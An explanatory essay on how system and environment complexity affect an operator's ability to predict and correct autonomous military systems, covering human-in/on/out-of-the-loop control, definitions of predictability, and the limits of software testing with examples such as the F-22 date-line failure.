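# How Complexity Affects the Prediction and Control of Autonomous Military Systems

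## Control as prediction and correction

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it. The term covers toasters and thermostats as well as aircraft autopilots, missile defences and drones that pick their own targets. A person who hands a task to such a machine needs a way to make sure that it is done correctly. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2016) argues that this control has two parts. The operator has to predict accurately how the system will behave in the environment where it will work, including the conditions in which it will fail, and be able to take corrective action when it departs from what the operator intended.

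Prediction and correction reduce risk in different ways. Prediction lowers the probability of failure, because an operator who knows where the system goes wrong can avoid using it there. Correction limits the harm the system does before someone stops it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. Up to a point, one ability can make up for a lack of the other. A household doesn't need to watch a thermostat whose behaviour it knows thoroughly, and a few surprises from a slow robot on a closed track are tolerable if someone is ready to stop it. But if a machine is fast, not fully understood and out of reach, the operator can neither predict its failures nor correct them in time.

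In this account, the operator is the person who decides to use the system, supervises it, or both. This includes an officer who orders a launch and a sailor who watches the console afterwards. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense (DoD), the main American policy on these weapons, was first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the revision defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which leaves open whether an officer who only orders the launch is one.

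A failure is behaviour that departs from what the operator intended, whether or not any part has broken. An alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. works perfectly but fails to wake its owner. The 2012 directive covered a similarly wide range of causes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes its list, which includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks. Scharre imagines an armed drone that finds and attacks a legitimate enemy target while on patrol during a crisis. Although an engineer might call this a success, it is a failure if the operator did not want an engagement at that moment, and it could start a war.

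Scharre uses the term *effective* control to distinguish his subject from the "meaningful human control" of the legal and ethical debate, which requires more. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) identifies three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control. An operator could therefore have effective control of a weapon and still use it unlawfully.

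Some military researchers would replace "control" with "command". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that meaningful human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who micromanages it. Under command, the human states an intent and its limits, and the machine works out the rest. Their objection applies to control understood as constant steering, but much less to Scharre's version, because a commander who delegates also relies on knowing what the subordinate will do with an order and on being able to countermand it.

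*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American rules for weapons with those for driverless cars and divides them in nearly the same way as Scharre, into direct control (whether a human can override the machine) and indirect control (how far its performance can be trusted). Directive 3000.09 includes both. It requires rigorous testing before a weapon enters service, and it calls for a weapon to stop or ask the operator if it cannot carry out an engagement as intended. Indirect control differs slightly from prediction in Scharre's sense, because trust in a machine's performance can rest on a good average record, while prediction requires knowing where the exceptions lie.

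### In, on and out of the loop

How quickly anyone can correct a system depends first on the arrangement between human and machine, and here the field has a standard vocabulary.

With a human *in the loop*, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. A computer, for example, may download an update and then ask before installing it. The Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, reportedly works the same way. It can recognise and track targets by itself, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the firm's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack.

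With a human *on the loop*, the machine keeps going unless somebody stops it, as in a self-driving car with an attentive person at the wheel. Militaries use this arrangement to defend ships, vehicles and bases against incoming missiles and rockets, which can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. In the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, Scharre found that at least 30 nations had such defences in service or development. The operators are on the same vehicle or base as the weapon, so they can override the hardware by hand if the software goes wrong.

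With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time. A thermostat in an empty house runs this way until its owner comes home. So does the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it detects a target). The Harpy can search a wide area for enemy radars for more than two and a half hours, and it dives into the first one that fits its criteria. Its operators know roughly where radars may be but not which one it will hit, and they may be unable to recall it.

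Having a human in the loop does not by itself guarantee much control. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every recommended strike exercises little judgment. Scharre similarly writes that approval is a safeguard only if the operator has enough information to refuse. American policy does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement a myth.

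DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the loop worked well for simpler, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. The argument has some merit, because the three terms don't describe what happens inside the machine. They still specify when a person can step in, which is narrower but something any operator needs to know.

### Supervision, complexity and task

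Scharre's chapter treats the type of human control, the complexity of the machine and the task as independent of one another, and ordinary cases support this. The loop terms describe only the type of human control, so a machine that operates with a human out of the loop is not necessarily more sophisticated than one with a human in the loop.

The thermostat in the empty house has no supervisor and hardly any complexity. If its owner can watch and adjust it from a phone, a human is back on the loop, but the rule that turns the heating on has not changed. The Altius, by contrast, is a sophisticated machine with a human in the loop. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator *on* the loop, and Just Security notes that it could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one through its design and operating procedures. A change of procedure could therefore change the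 type of control without changing the machine's complexity.

The task a machine performs varies independently of its complexity and the human's role. A toaster and a land mine both run on a simple mechanical switch, and both leave the human out of the loop once they are set, but they differ in what happens when the switch trips.

A single machine may be autonomous in some functions but not in others. Firlej and Taeihagh give the example of the Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun that uses motion detectors to find targets by itself but does not fire, navigate or move by itself. A driverless car chooses its own route to a destination that a passenger has chosen. Whether such a machine is "fully autonomous" therefore depends on which function is meant.

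The American HARM, a missile that homes on radar emissions, needs nothing from its operator after launch. Scharre still classes it as semi-autonomous, because the task in question is *selecting and engaging* a target. The HARM's ability to search is so limited that the operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar, and in that sense a human has already selected the target.

Everyday vocabulary hides most of these distinctions. People tend to call a machine *automatic* if it responds in a simple way (a toaster, a mine), *automated* if it follows more complex rules, and *autonomous* if it learns or adapts. Scharre classes mechanical thermostats as automatic, programmable ones as automated, and the Nest, which learns a household's habits, as autonomous. The boundaries between the groups are unclear. Scharre lists self-driving vehicles as automated but elsewhere in the same paper follows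 common usage and writes of "an autonomous car".

"Autonomous" can mean either that a machine is unsupervised or that it is sophisticated. All three thermostats are fully autonomous in an empty house in the first sense, but only the Nest is in the second. Legal texts have the same ambiguity. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A mine arguably fits this definition, so DoD (2012), the directive's first edition, exempts mines by name. The broad sense, in which anything that performs its task alone is autonomous, at least lets us ask about complexity without building the answer into the definition.

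### Simple and complex, machine and surroundings

In Scharre's account, complexity matters mainly because it affects prediction. His central claim is that simpler systems in simpler environments are easier to predict but can do less. System complexity here means the number and interdependence of the parts, states and rules that determine what the machine does. Environment complexity means how many conditions the machine can meet, including the enemy's actions, how varied they are, and how readily they change.

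A simple or complicated machine can work in a simple or complicated place, which gives four combinations. Williams and Scharre's volume mentions aircraft that land themselves on carriers more precisely and reliably than human pilots do. Their software is elaborate, but the task hardly varies and the ship is friendly, although the deck pitches and the wind shifts. At the other extreme is a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays a *New York Times* investigation according to which operators directed the drone to the station and its image-recognition software then chose the exact target, apparently some propane tanks.

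| | Simpler environment | More complex environment |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler system | HARM missile, fired at one known or likely radar; in flight for about four and a half minutes | Harpy, searching a wide area for any radar that fits its criteria for more than two and a half hours |
| More complex system | Uninhabited aircraft landing itself on its own side's carrier | Drone that picks its target by image recognition in a city, as reported from Zaporizhzhia |

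These placements are matters of degree (a HARM is simple only by comparison). The top row is the most instructive because, as Scharre points out, a HARM and a Harpy could carry the same seeker and targeting algorithm. From left to right, the algorithm is exposed to more of the world. Someone who fires a HARM can consider a particular radar and see, for instance, that it stands among civilians in a town, while someone who launches a Harpy can only judge what attacking radars in that area would generally involve. The Harpy's operator knows the targeting rule just as well but can foresee less of what will result from applying it.

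Systems further down the table are more capable, meaning they can succeed at a wider range of tasks and in more conditions. Scharre notes that simple machines are brittle. They fail, sometimes badly, outside the conditions their designers allowed for, while more sophisticated machines can take more variables into account and cope with more situations. He also argues that a complex system may behave predictably and safely almost all the time, contrary to the common view that such systems are simply unpredictable. But the operator is less confident about where the exceptions are, so a machine that fails less often may also fail in ways that are harder to foresee.

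The step from there to a general trade-off is the weakest part of the argument. Scharre writes that more sophisticated systems are more complex "by necessity", and that this complexity can make them less transparent even to well-trained operators. The accidents and examples he cites show that this happens, but not that it is unavoidable.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons in November 2026, after a UN review conference in Geneva had given governments two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such a ban would most restrict the most capable weapons if greater capability always makes a weapon less predictable, but otherwise designers could comply by building weapons differently. Two questions remain. How much does complexity, in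 the machine or its surroundings, weaken an operator's ability to predict and correct a system? Is that loss unavoidable in a more capable machine?

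## What it means for a system to be predictable

Whether complexity makes a machine harder to predict depends on what someone is trying to predict about it, and the debate over autonomous weapons has often left this vague. Governments had been discussing these weapons at the UN for several years when *Mystery Machines* (2020), an announcement from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), mentioned "significant ambiguity" over what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. Predictability here means how well a given person can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. This definition leaves open who the person is, how much they know about the conditions, and what counts as "what a system will do".

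### Actions, rates and conditions

The operator of a patrol drone could try to predict a single action, such as whether the drone will turn left at a particular ridge. They could also try to predict how many of the next hundred flights will go wrong, or in what conditions, such as heavy rain or radio jamming. Being able to predict one of these may be little help in predicting the others. For example, an insurer can estimate quite closely how many of its customers will crash their cars this year without knowing where the crashes will happen.

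Scharre argues that complex systems are usually predictable, but that their operators are less sure of the conditions under which they are not. Someone could watch a machine work five hundred times, rightly expect it to work tomorrow, and still not know which circumstances would make it fail. A long run of successful tests sets an upper bound on the failure rate, but is much less useful for finding the failures that remain.

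Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, sound more pessimistic and describe these weapons as "inherently unpredictable", but their position is closer to the previous one than it appears. They describe a "known unknowns" paradox, in which we have reason to expect harm because all autonomous systems fail, even if nobody knows when or how the harm will happen. The paradox disappears once we distinguish how often a system fails from the conditions under which it fails. A commander can be sure that the failure rate is above zero without knowing anything about which missions will fail.

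People can foresee some failures of autonomous systems. When UNIDIR announced Arthur Holland Michel's study, he said that the failure modes of these systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Inevitable" is reasonable for any complex machine, but "unforeseeable" is too strong as a general description.

### Why reliability is not enough

Suppose an army has two models of drone. System A fails on 10% of its flights, at random. System B also fails on 10% of its flights, but it always fails in fog and never fails otherwise, and the army's base has fog on one day in ten. Reliability is how often a system performs as intended in given conditions, so the two drones are equally reliable in the base's usual weather. An operator can avoid all of B's failures by keeping it on the ground in fog, but can't reduce A's failure rate by choosing when to fly, because every flight is equally likely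 to fail.

| Expected failures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flights, 10 of them in fog | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but the operator cancels the flights in fog | 9 in 90 flights | 0 in 90 flights |
| 100 flights from a foggier base, 40 of them in fog, none cancelled | 10 | 40 |

The bottom row shows how an average can mislead. A's failure rate is the same everywhere, but B's 10% depended partly on the weather at the first base. Someone who knew only that average would underestimate how often B fails after it is moved.

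A's operator can sometimes reduce the risk by sending a second drone. If the only danger is that a drone fails to arrive, and failures are independent, sending two cuts the chance that none arrives from 10% to 1%. Sending two Bs into fog does not help. But if a failure means striking the wrong target, sending a second A raises the chance of at least one wrong strike from 10% to 19%.

B is 100% reliable in clear air and 0% reliable in fog. Knowing this helps an operator predict whether B will work only if the operator can tell before launch whether there will be fog at the destination. An operator who lacks either piece of information can predict B no better than A. Predictability therefore depends on what the operator knows as well as on the machine's reliability, however finely that is measured.

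System A might also be a B that nobody has worked out yet. Its failures might look random because they depend on the temperature of a part that no one measures. Statisticians call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge could reduce it and *aleatoric* if it comes from real randomness, and an operator looking at a list of failures may be unable to tell which kind they have. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects AI to bring both problems to weapons. She lists "latent failure modes", weaknesses that stay hidden until the wrong circumstances arise, and separately warns that generative AI can introduce uncontrolled non-determinism, meaning that the same situation doesn't always produce the same behaviour. Engineers who find a latent failure mode may be able to turn an A into a B, but searching longer won't do this for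 a machine whose failures really are random.

### Predicting behaviour and predicting success

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares et al., 2026) builds a general theory around cases like these. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate an AI system's "validity indicators", which are measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. Its main example is six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog. The failures of two more depend on both factors in fairly simple ways, while fog and bends explain little about the failures of the last two. Although all six succeed equally often, Zhou and colleagues would choose one whose failures a passenger can predict.

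They also give a way of measuring this. First, choose a family of forecasters and limit its resources, for example the data it can use or the number of features it can consider. Each forecaster states a probability that a particular journey will succeed, and a scoring rule penalises it according to what actually happens. The unpredictability of the system, Q, is the average penalty of the best forecaster in the family:

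Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome, S is the penalty, E is the average over journeys, and the minimum is over the allowed forecasters. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0.

For System A, the best possible forecast is a 10% chance of failure every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. For System B, a forecaster who gets accurate fog reports has a penalty of 0, while one who doesn't has 0.09, the same as for A. Q therefore depends on the machine, its surroundings and what the forecaster knows.

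A high success rate and high predictability are different things, and Zhou and colleagues make the point with software that sorts consumer complaints into five departments. A sorter that is always right is perfectly predictable, but so is one that is always wrong. Their figures for the cases in between are more doubtful. They give a sorter that picks departments at random a predictability of 0.20, the same as its accuracy, although their measure is the chance of correctly guessing whether the sorter will be right. Somebody who bet on a mistake every time would win 80% of the bets. (They would still have no idea which complaints had reached the right department, so a high share of correct guesses can hide a lack of useful knowledge.)

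*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, introduces the "validity envelope", the largest set of situations in which the expected success is above one chosen level and the forecasting error is below another. If the army demands 95% success, System B's envelope contains every flight without fog, while System A has no envelope. A validity envelope is similar to what engineers call an operating envelope, the set of conditions within which tests or proofs have established how a system behaves. But the validity envelope is less demanding, since a good probabilistic forecast is enough.

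Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, ask a broader question: "what will an AI system do?" They call the lack of a good answer the *predictability problem*, which covers both correct and incorrect outcomes. They want to know whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome at the time of deployment, not whether it follows logically from the way the system works. They argue that even a system with no design errors may produce outcomes that are formally correct but that nobody wanted or expected.

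The two accounts disagree about surprising successes. If a delivery robot takes an odd route but arrives on time, Zhou and colleagues would consider it predictable because they only need to predict its arrival. Taddeo and colleagues would still say that it did something unforeseen. For weapons, it is often better to ask the broader question of whether the system will do anything unforeseen. Scharre's drone that attacks a legitimate target during a crisis would count as a success on any indicator that measures valid targets destroyed, even though the attack could start a war. One could add an indicator for whether the system starts a war, but only after someone has thought of that risk.

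A prediction of whether a system will succeed also leaves out how it would fail. In fog, System B might land, fly in circles or fire at the wrong vehicle. A forecast that the flight will fail does not distinguish between these outcomes, which differ greatly in how much harm they do and how easily an operator can step in.

### Predictability and understanding

Holland Michel's UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) pairs predictability with *understandability*. An AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. In the text for an event on the subject, UNIDIR also asks what these qualities mean "in a technical and operational sense". On a natural reading, technical predictability means that the machine will perform in service as it did in testing, and operational predictability means that its users can foresee what it will do on a particular mission, in that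 day's weather and against that enemy. A system can have the first without the second. The Harpy loitering munition may search and dive in the same way every time, but the people who launch it don't know which radar it will hit.

Testing cannot establish in advance how predictable a system will be in operation. According to Spazian and colleagues, who summarise Holland Michel's findings, predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, because they depend on the environment and on how well the people involved can understand the system.

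Writers disagree about whether an operator needs to understand a machine to predict what it will do. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that users need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it "we will lose predictability". Zhou and colleagues see less need for this, arguing that passengers can trust a self-driving car without knowing how its software works, as long as they can tell from the weather and the roads whether it will cope. Much of ordinary life supports their view. For example, people who can't explain the tides can still predict them with a tide table.

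But a record of past performance is most useful in conditions like those in the record. Suppose one operator of System B has a log showing that it fails in fog, while another knows that it fails because its camera can't see through fog. The second operator will also worry about smoke and dust, even if no drone has yet flown through either. The two can predict B equally well until it encounters smoke or dust. This suggests that Zhou and colleagues are right about familiar conditions, but that Article 36 is right about the new conditions that are common in war.

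### Predictable to whom?

The designer of a weapon may know its rules thoroughly but not where an army will use it. A trained operator knows the rules in less detail but understands the situation better. The commander who orders its use knows the plan for the whole operation but may know very little about the machine. Scharre adds that even the designers of a complex system may not understand how it works.

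Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, shows how widely the knowledge needed to predict a system's behaviour can be scattered. In his imaginary case, a lieutenant general sends 50 autonomous weapons to a war in the Persian Gulf region. A major assigns one of them to a platoon fighting in Sana'a, and a lieutenant orders it to strike any sniper nests it detects. All three officers have given similar orders before without incident, but this weapon fires at a house and kills ten civilians. It had fought in the Caucasus, where houses with similar features often hid snipers. Soldiers who knew the street would have realised that glare from a nearby glass building made this house a poor position for a sniper.

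Predicting that strike would have required knowing how the weapon was programmed, what it had learned in the Caucasus, and how the sun's glare fell on one street. Scherer calls the first "type training" and the second "unit familiarity". A soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other M777, whereas two learning weapons of the same model may behave differently because they have been through different battles. His example depends on a machine that keeps learning in service. If its software were fixed, officers would need only type training to understand the machine, but they would still need to know about the glare.

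The forecaster can be a person or a machine. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions that the system can estimate its own confidence, or that developers can train a separate model on the system's past successes and failures. Either method could warn an operator about conditions they would have overlooked, but the operator then has to know when the warning is likely to be wrong.

Bystanders also need to predict what a system will do. A driver approaching an automated checkpoint wants to know what kind of movement the machine will treat as a threat, and can judge this only from its outward behaviour.

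A military wants its designers, operators and commanders to be able to predict what a weapon will do, because they have to decide how to build it and where to use it. It doesn't want the enemy to be able to predict this, since an opponent who can anticipate a weapon can avoid it or trick it. Both aims can be met because predictability depends on what the observer knows. For example, a patrol boat could choose its route with a formula that turns a secret number into a random-looking sequence. Officers who have the number can list every turn in advance, while an enemy who watches the boat for a month may learn nothing about its next turn.

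Secrecy works less well for the conditions under which a system fails. Officers can keep a route secret, but an enemy who watches System B or captures one may learn that it is blind in fog. B fails in a regular way, which makes it easier to manage than A but also gives an opponent a pattern to discover. Anything an army tells civilians about how to stay safe from a weapon will also soon reach the enemy.

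### Mines, chaos and self-driving cars

A land mine works by one of the simplest rules of any weapon. It explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. Yet the soldier who lays one can't predict who will set it off. It could be an enemy soldier the next morning or a farmer ten years later.

Whether the mine is predictable depends on what we include in the "given conditions". If we include the footstep, the explosion is practically certain. If we include only what the soldier knows when laying the mine, the outcome is very uncertain. For questions of control, the conditions must be what people know when they decide, so Taddeo and colleagues are right to tie foresight to the time of deployment. By that standard, the soldier can predict what will set off the mine but not whom it will harm. A simpler trigger wouldn't make the victim easier to predict, but a fence or a timer that disarms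 the mine would.

A deterministic system always does the same thing from the same starting point. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, its unpredictability is therefore zero in principle, if every computable forecasting method is allowed. In practice, however, finding the perfect forecaster can be intractable.

Chaotic systems are the classic example of how hard prediction can be. One such system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). The rule is fully known, but a small error in the starting value doubles, on average, with each step. An error of one in a million ruins the forecast after about twenty steps, and measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps. The long-run pattern is still predictable, because for almost any starting value, x is above 0.75 on one third of the steps.

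Suppose a machine ran on this rule and failed whenever x went above 0.75. Its operator would know the rule and the failure rate exactly but could not predict whether the machine would fail at step 50. For planning purposes, the machine is like System A, although nothing in it is random.

Determinism doesn't guarantee the predictability an operator needs. It isn't necessary either, because a robot that picks at random among five safe routes is still predictably safe. Cummings' worry about non-determinism therefore matters most when random variation affects whether the system does its job properly, as it easily could in a weapon that has to identify targets.

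The last case is a self-driving car in a crowded city. Nobody can list its stops before it sets off, and Scharre points out that this is the reason for having such a car. If a passenger could work out every stop and turn in advance, the car could follow a fixed script. Zhou and colleagues agree that predicting each action is neither possible nor necessary. Passengers can know conditional facts, such as that the car will stop at red lights and for people crossing the road, without knowing when those stops will happen.

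A passenger in a self-driving car may be certain that it stops for pedestrians and still not know whether it will recognise someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road as a pedestrian. To predict the car's behaviour there, the passenger would need to know how it recognises objects as well as which traffic rules it follows.

Predicting individual actions also matters less when most of them are harmless. A passenger rarely cares which streets a self-driving car takes, whereas a commander cares very much whom a weapon strikes and may have to answer for it. Knowing the rule by which the weapon chooses targets is valuable, but for some missions the commander will also need to know before launch which targets the rule will select.

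## Complexity inside the system and the limits of testing

Knowing the rule by which a weapon chooses targets helps a commander only if the software follows that rule. This is hard to check even in conventional software, where people wrote every instruction. Programmers make mistakes, pieces of code that work on their own interfere with each other, and the number of situations to check soon exceeds what any test programme can cover.

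### Defects

A defect is a mistake in a program that can cause a failure. Scharre cites a software industry average of 15 to 50 defects per thousand lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous internal testing. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines. At the average rate, that much code would contain 300,000 to a million defects, and even at the lower rate, 2,000 to 10,000. These estimates are rough. The defect rates come from a programming handbook published in 2004, and a misspelt menu label counts the same as an error in the flight controls.

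A defect count is also a poor guide to how often a program fails. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduce data from an experiment in which researchers repaired a program one defect at a time. The earliest version in the data failed on 98% of inputs, the next on 11% and the one after that on 0.26%. The sixth failed on about one input in 1,300. Testing first finds the defects that cause frequent failures, which are also the ones an operator would have learned to expect. The remaining defects cause rare and odd failures, which is one reason a more reliable program can be harder to predict when it does fail.

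With enough money, engineers can make a large program nearly free of defects. According to Scharre, NASA got the number of errors in the space shuttle's software down to zero, presumably meaning zero known errors, by having teams of engineers go through it in a very labour-intensive process. The shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, and he thinks the same process would not be feasible for programs with millions.

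In February 2007, a small defect caused the computers on a group of F-22 fighters to fail at the international date line. The aircraft were flying from Hawaii to Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment. Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007) reported that the pilots tried to reboot without success and that tanker aircraft led them back to Hawaii. An F-22 has a pilot, but the pilot relies on computers for navigation.

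Accounts of how much failed differ widely. Scharre describes a total computer failure on eight aircraft that nearly ended in catastrophe. He relies on a CNN interview with Don Shepperd, a retired general, reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. Shepperd said "all systems dumped", but then listed only navigation, fuel and part of the communications as failing. The Air Force's own account, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), mentions only the navigation system. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* says six of twelve aircraft were affected.

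The Air Force never confirmed the cause. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the trouble was the jump in longitude from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east, not the change of date. Shepperd blamed an error in "a couple lines" of code among millions. Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's former chief weapons tester, told Government Executive that it is almost impossible to test such complex software thoroughly. Testers had flown the F-22 extensively from two air bases, in California and Nevada, both far from the date line.

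Christie's general point is sound, but the F-22 is a weak example of it. If the longitude explanation is right, the failure required only one condition, and a simulated flight across the line might well have exposed it. The case better illustrates how copies of a system share the same software defects. The Air Force had to fix roughly 87 aircraft, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007). Sending a second F-22 as a backup would have helped very little, because it would have had the same defect when it crossed the line.

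### Interactions and combinations

Parts that work correctly alone can fail together. The number of pairs of parts that could interact badly grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a thousand form nearly half a million. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its software failed to convert a number. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, the failure required only a higher horizontal velocity than that of the earlier Ariane 4. They also describe how a zero in one database field on the USS Yorktown led a program to divide by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

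Networks between weapons add still more connections. According to *The DoD’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, the American military used to evaluate systems in isolation, but those systems now depend on each other, so one faulty line of code or mismatched interface can cause problems across several services.

The number of possible combinations of conditions also limits testing. Suppose a drone's behaviour depends on twenty conditions that are each either true or false, such as whether it has a satellite signal or whether its fuel is low. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and at one test a second an engineer could try them all in about twelve days. With forty conditions there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, and testing them all would take about 35,000 years. A million computers working in parallel could test them in under two weeks, but another twenty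 conditions would bring the time back to roughly 35,000 years.

Real machines are harder to test than this, because most conditions have more than two possible values and the order of events often matters. Scharre quotes a 2015 report from the US Air Force's chief scientist, which concludes that autonomy software has "simply too many possible states" for exhaustive testing.

Nobody can test every combination of inputs, but the untested ones don't necessarily produce surprises. How much they matter depends on how many of them the software treats differently. A program with forty yes-or-no conditions has 1.1 trillion combinations of inputs, but if it ignores 39 of those conditions, it has only two behaviours.

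### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers cannot try every case, but they run a system many times in realistic conditions and it never fails. If the trials are independent and the system fails each one with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that value.

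| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

(For very short runs, 3/n is slightly too high, so the top row uses the exact formula.) If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of a system completing 3,000 trials without a failure would be at most one in twenty.

This result holds only for conditions like those in the trials, mixed in the same proportions, so 3,000 flights in clear air would not show how System B behaves in fog. The result also applies to only one version of the software. If engineers change the code after 2,900 clean trials, strictly speaking they have to start counting again, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

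The US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Pentagon's test office said that all of them "functioned as intended" and then took the bomb off its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The decision may still have been reasonable, since the office could also consider earlier tests and the bomb's design.

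Butler and Finelli apply this kind of arithmetic to software that lives depend on. They take a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

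They then consider two ways to shorten the wait. Engineers sometimes plot how fast a program improves as they repair it and extrapolate the curve. For the program that started by failing on 98% of inputs, the curve implies that engineers must remove 23 defects before it meets the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Running tests much faster than real time could cut the expected time to 1.3 years for a machine that makes one decision a day, but it would help less with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs every second.

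Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't establish independence for very reliable software. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would probably show no joint failures, even though that rate could be a thousand times higher than independence implied.

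Few weapons need to meet a one-in-a-billion standard. An army can tolerate a missile that fails on one launch in fifty, but it will want much better odds against a missile attacking its own troops. If it would accept such an attack on one mission in 100,000, it needs 300,000 trials without one. Nobody will fire that many missiles. A simulator can run the trials, but the result depends on whether the simulated world contains whatever would cause the failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability one can justify scientifically is "relatively modest", which seems right for evidence from testing alone.

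### Testing combinations instead of everything

Testers can do much better than picking cases at random if most failures depend on only a few conditions. Three two-way switches have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to try every pair of switches in every pair of positions:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off |
| B | off | on | on |
| C | on | off | on |
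| D | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. For a larger system with forty switches, nine tests cover every pair, compared with 1.1 trillion for every combination. In one test, all the switches are off. Each switch is then on in five of the other eight tests, and no two switches have the same five. Any two sets of five out of eight overlap, so each pair of switches is on together at least once. Since the sets differ, there is also a test in which only the first switch of the pair is on and another in which only the second is on. There are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight, enough to give each of the forty switches a different set.

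The usefulness of testing small combinations of inputs depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. Kuhn and colleagues, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA, collected the available evidence. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, 97% involved flaws that testing every pair of conditions could have detected, and none involved a flaw that took more than four conditions to trigger. In reports on an early web browser and server, one or two conditions caused over 70% of failures, and no failure took more than six. A device with twenty inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible input combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

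This is the best answer to the argument based on the number of combinations, and it makes the 35,000-year figure seem rather less important. The F-22, Ariane 5 and Yorktown failures each seem to have required only one unusual condition.

The evidence has gaps, though. Another 233 medical recalls had too little information to analyse, and those may include the failures that were hardest to reproduce. A survey of known failures also can't include those that need ten conditions to occur together and haven't happened yet. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly addresses this by citing studies in which tests of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. However, exhaustive testing is possible only for fairly small programs, and NIST accepts that finding every defect can't be guaranteed.

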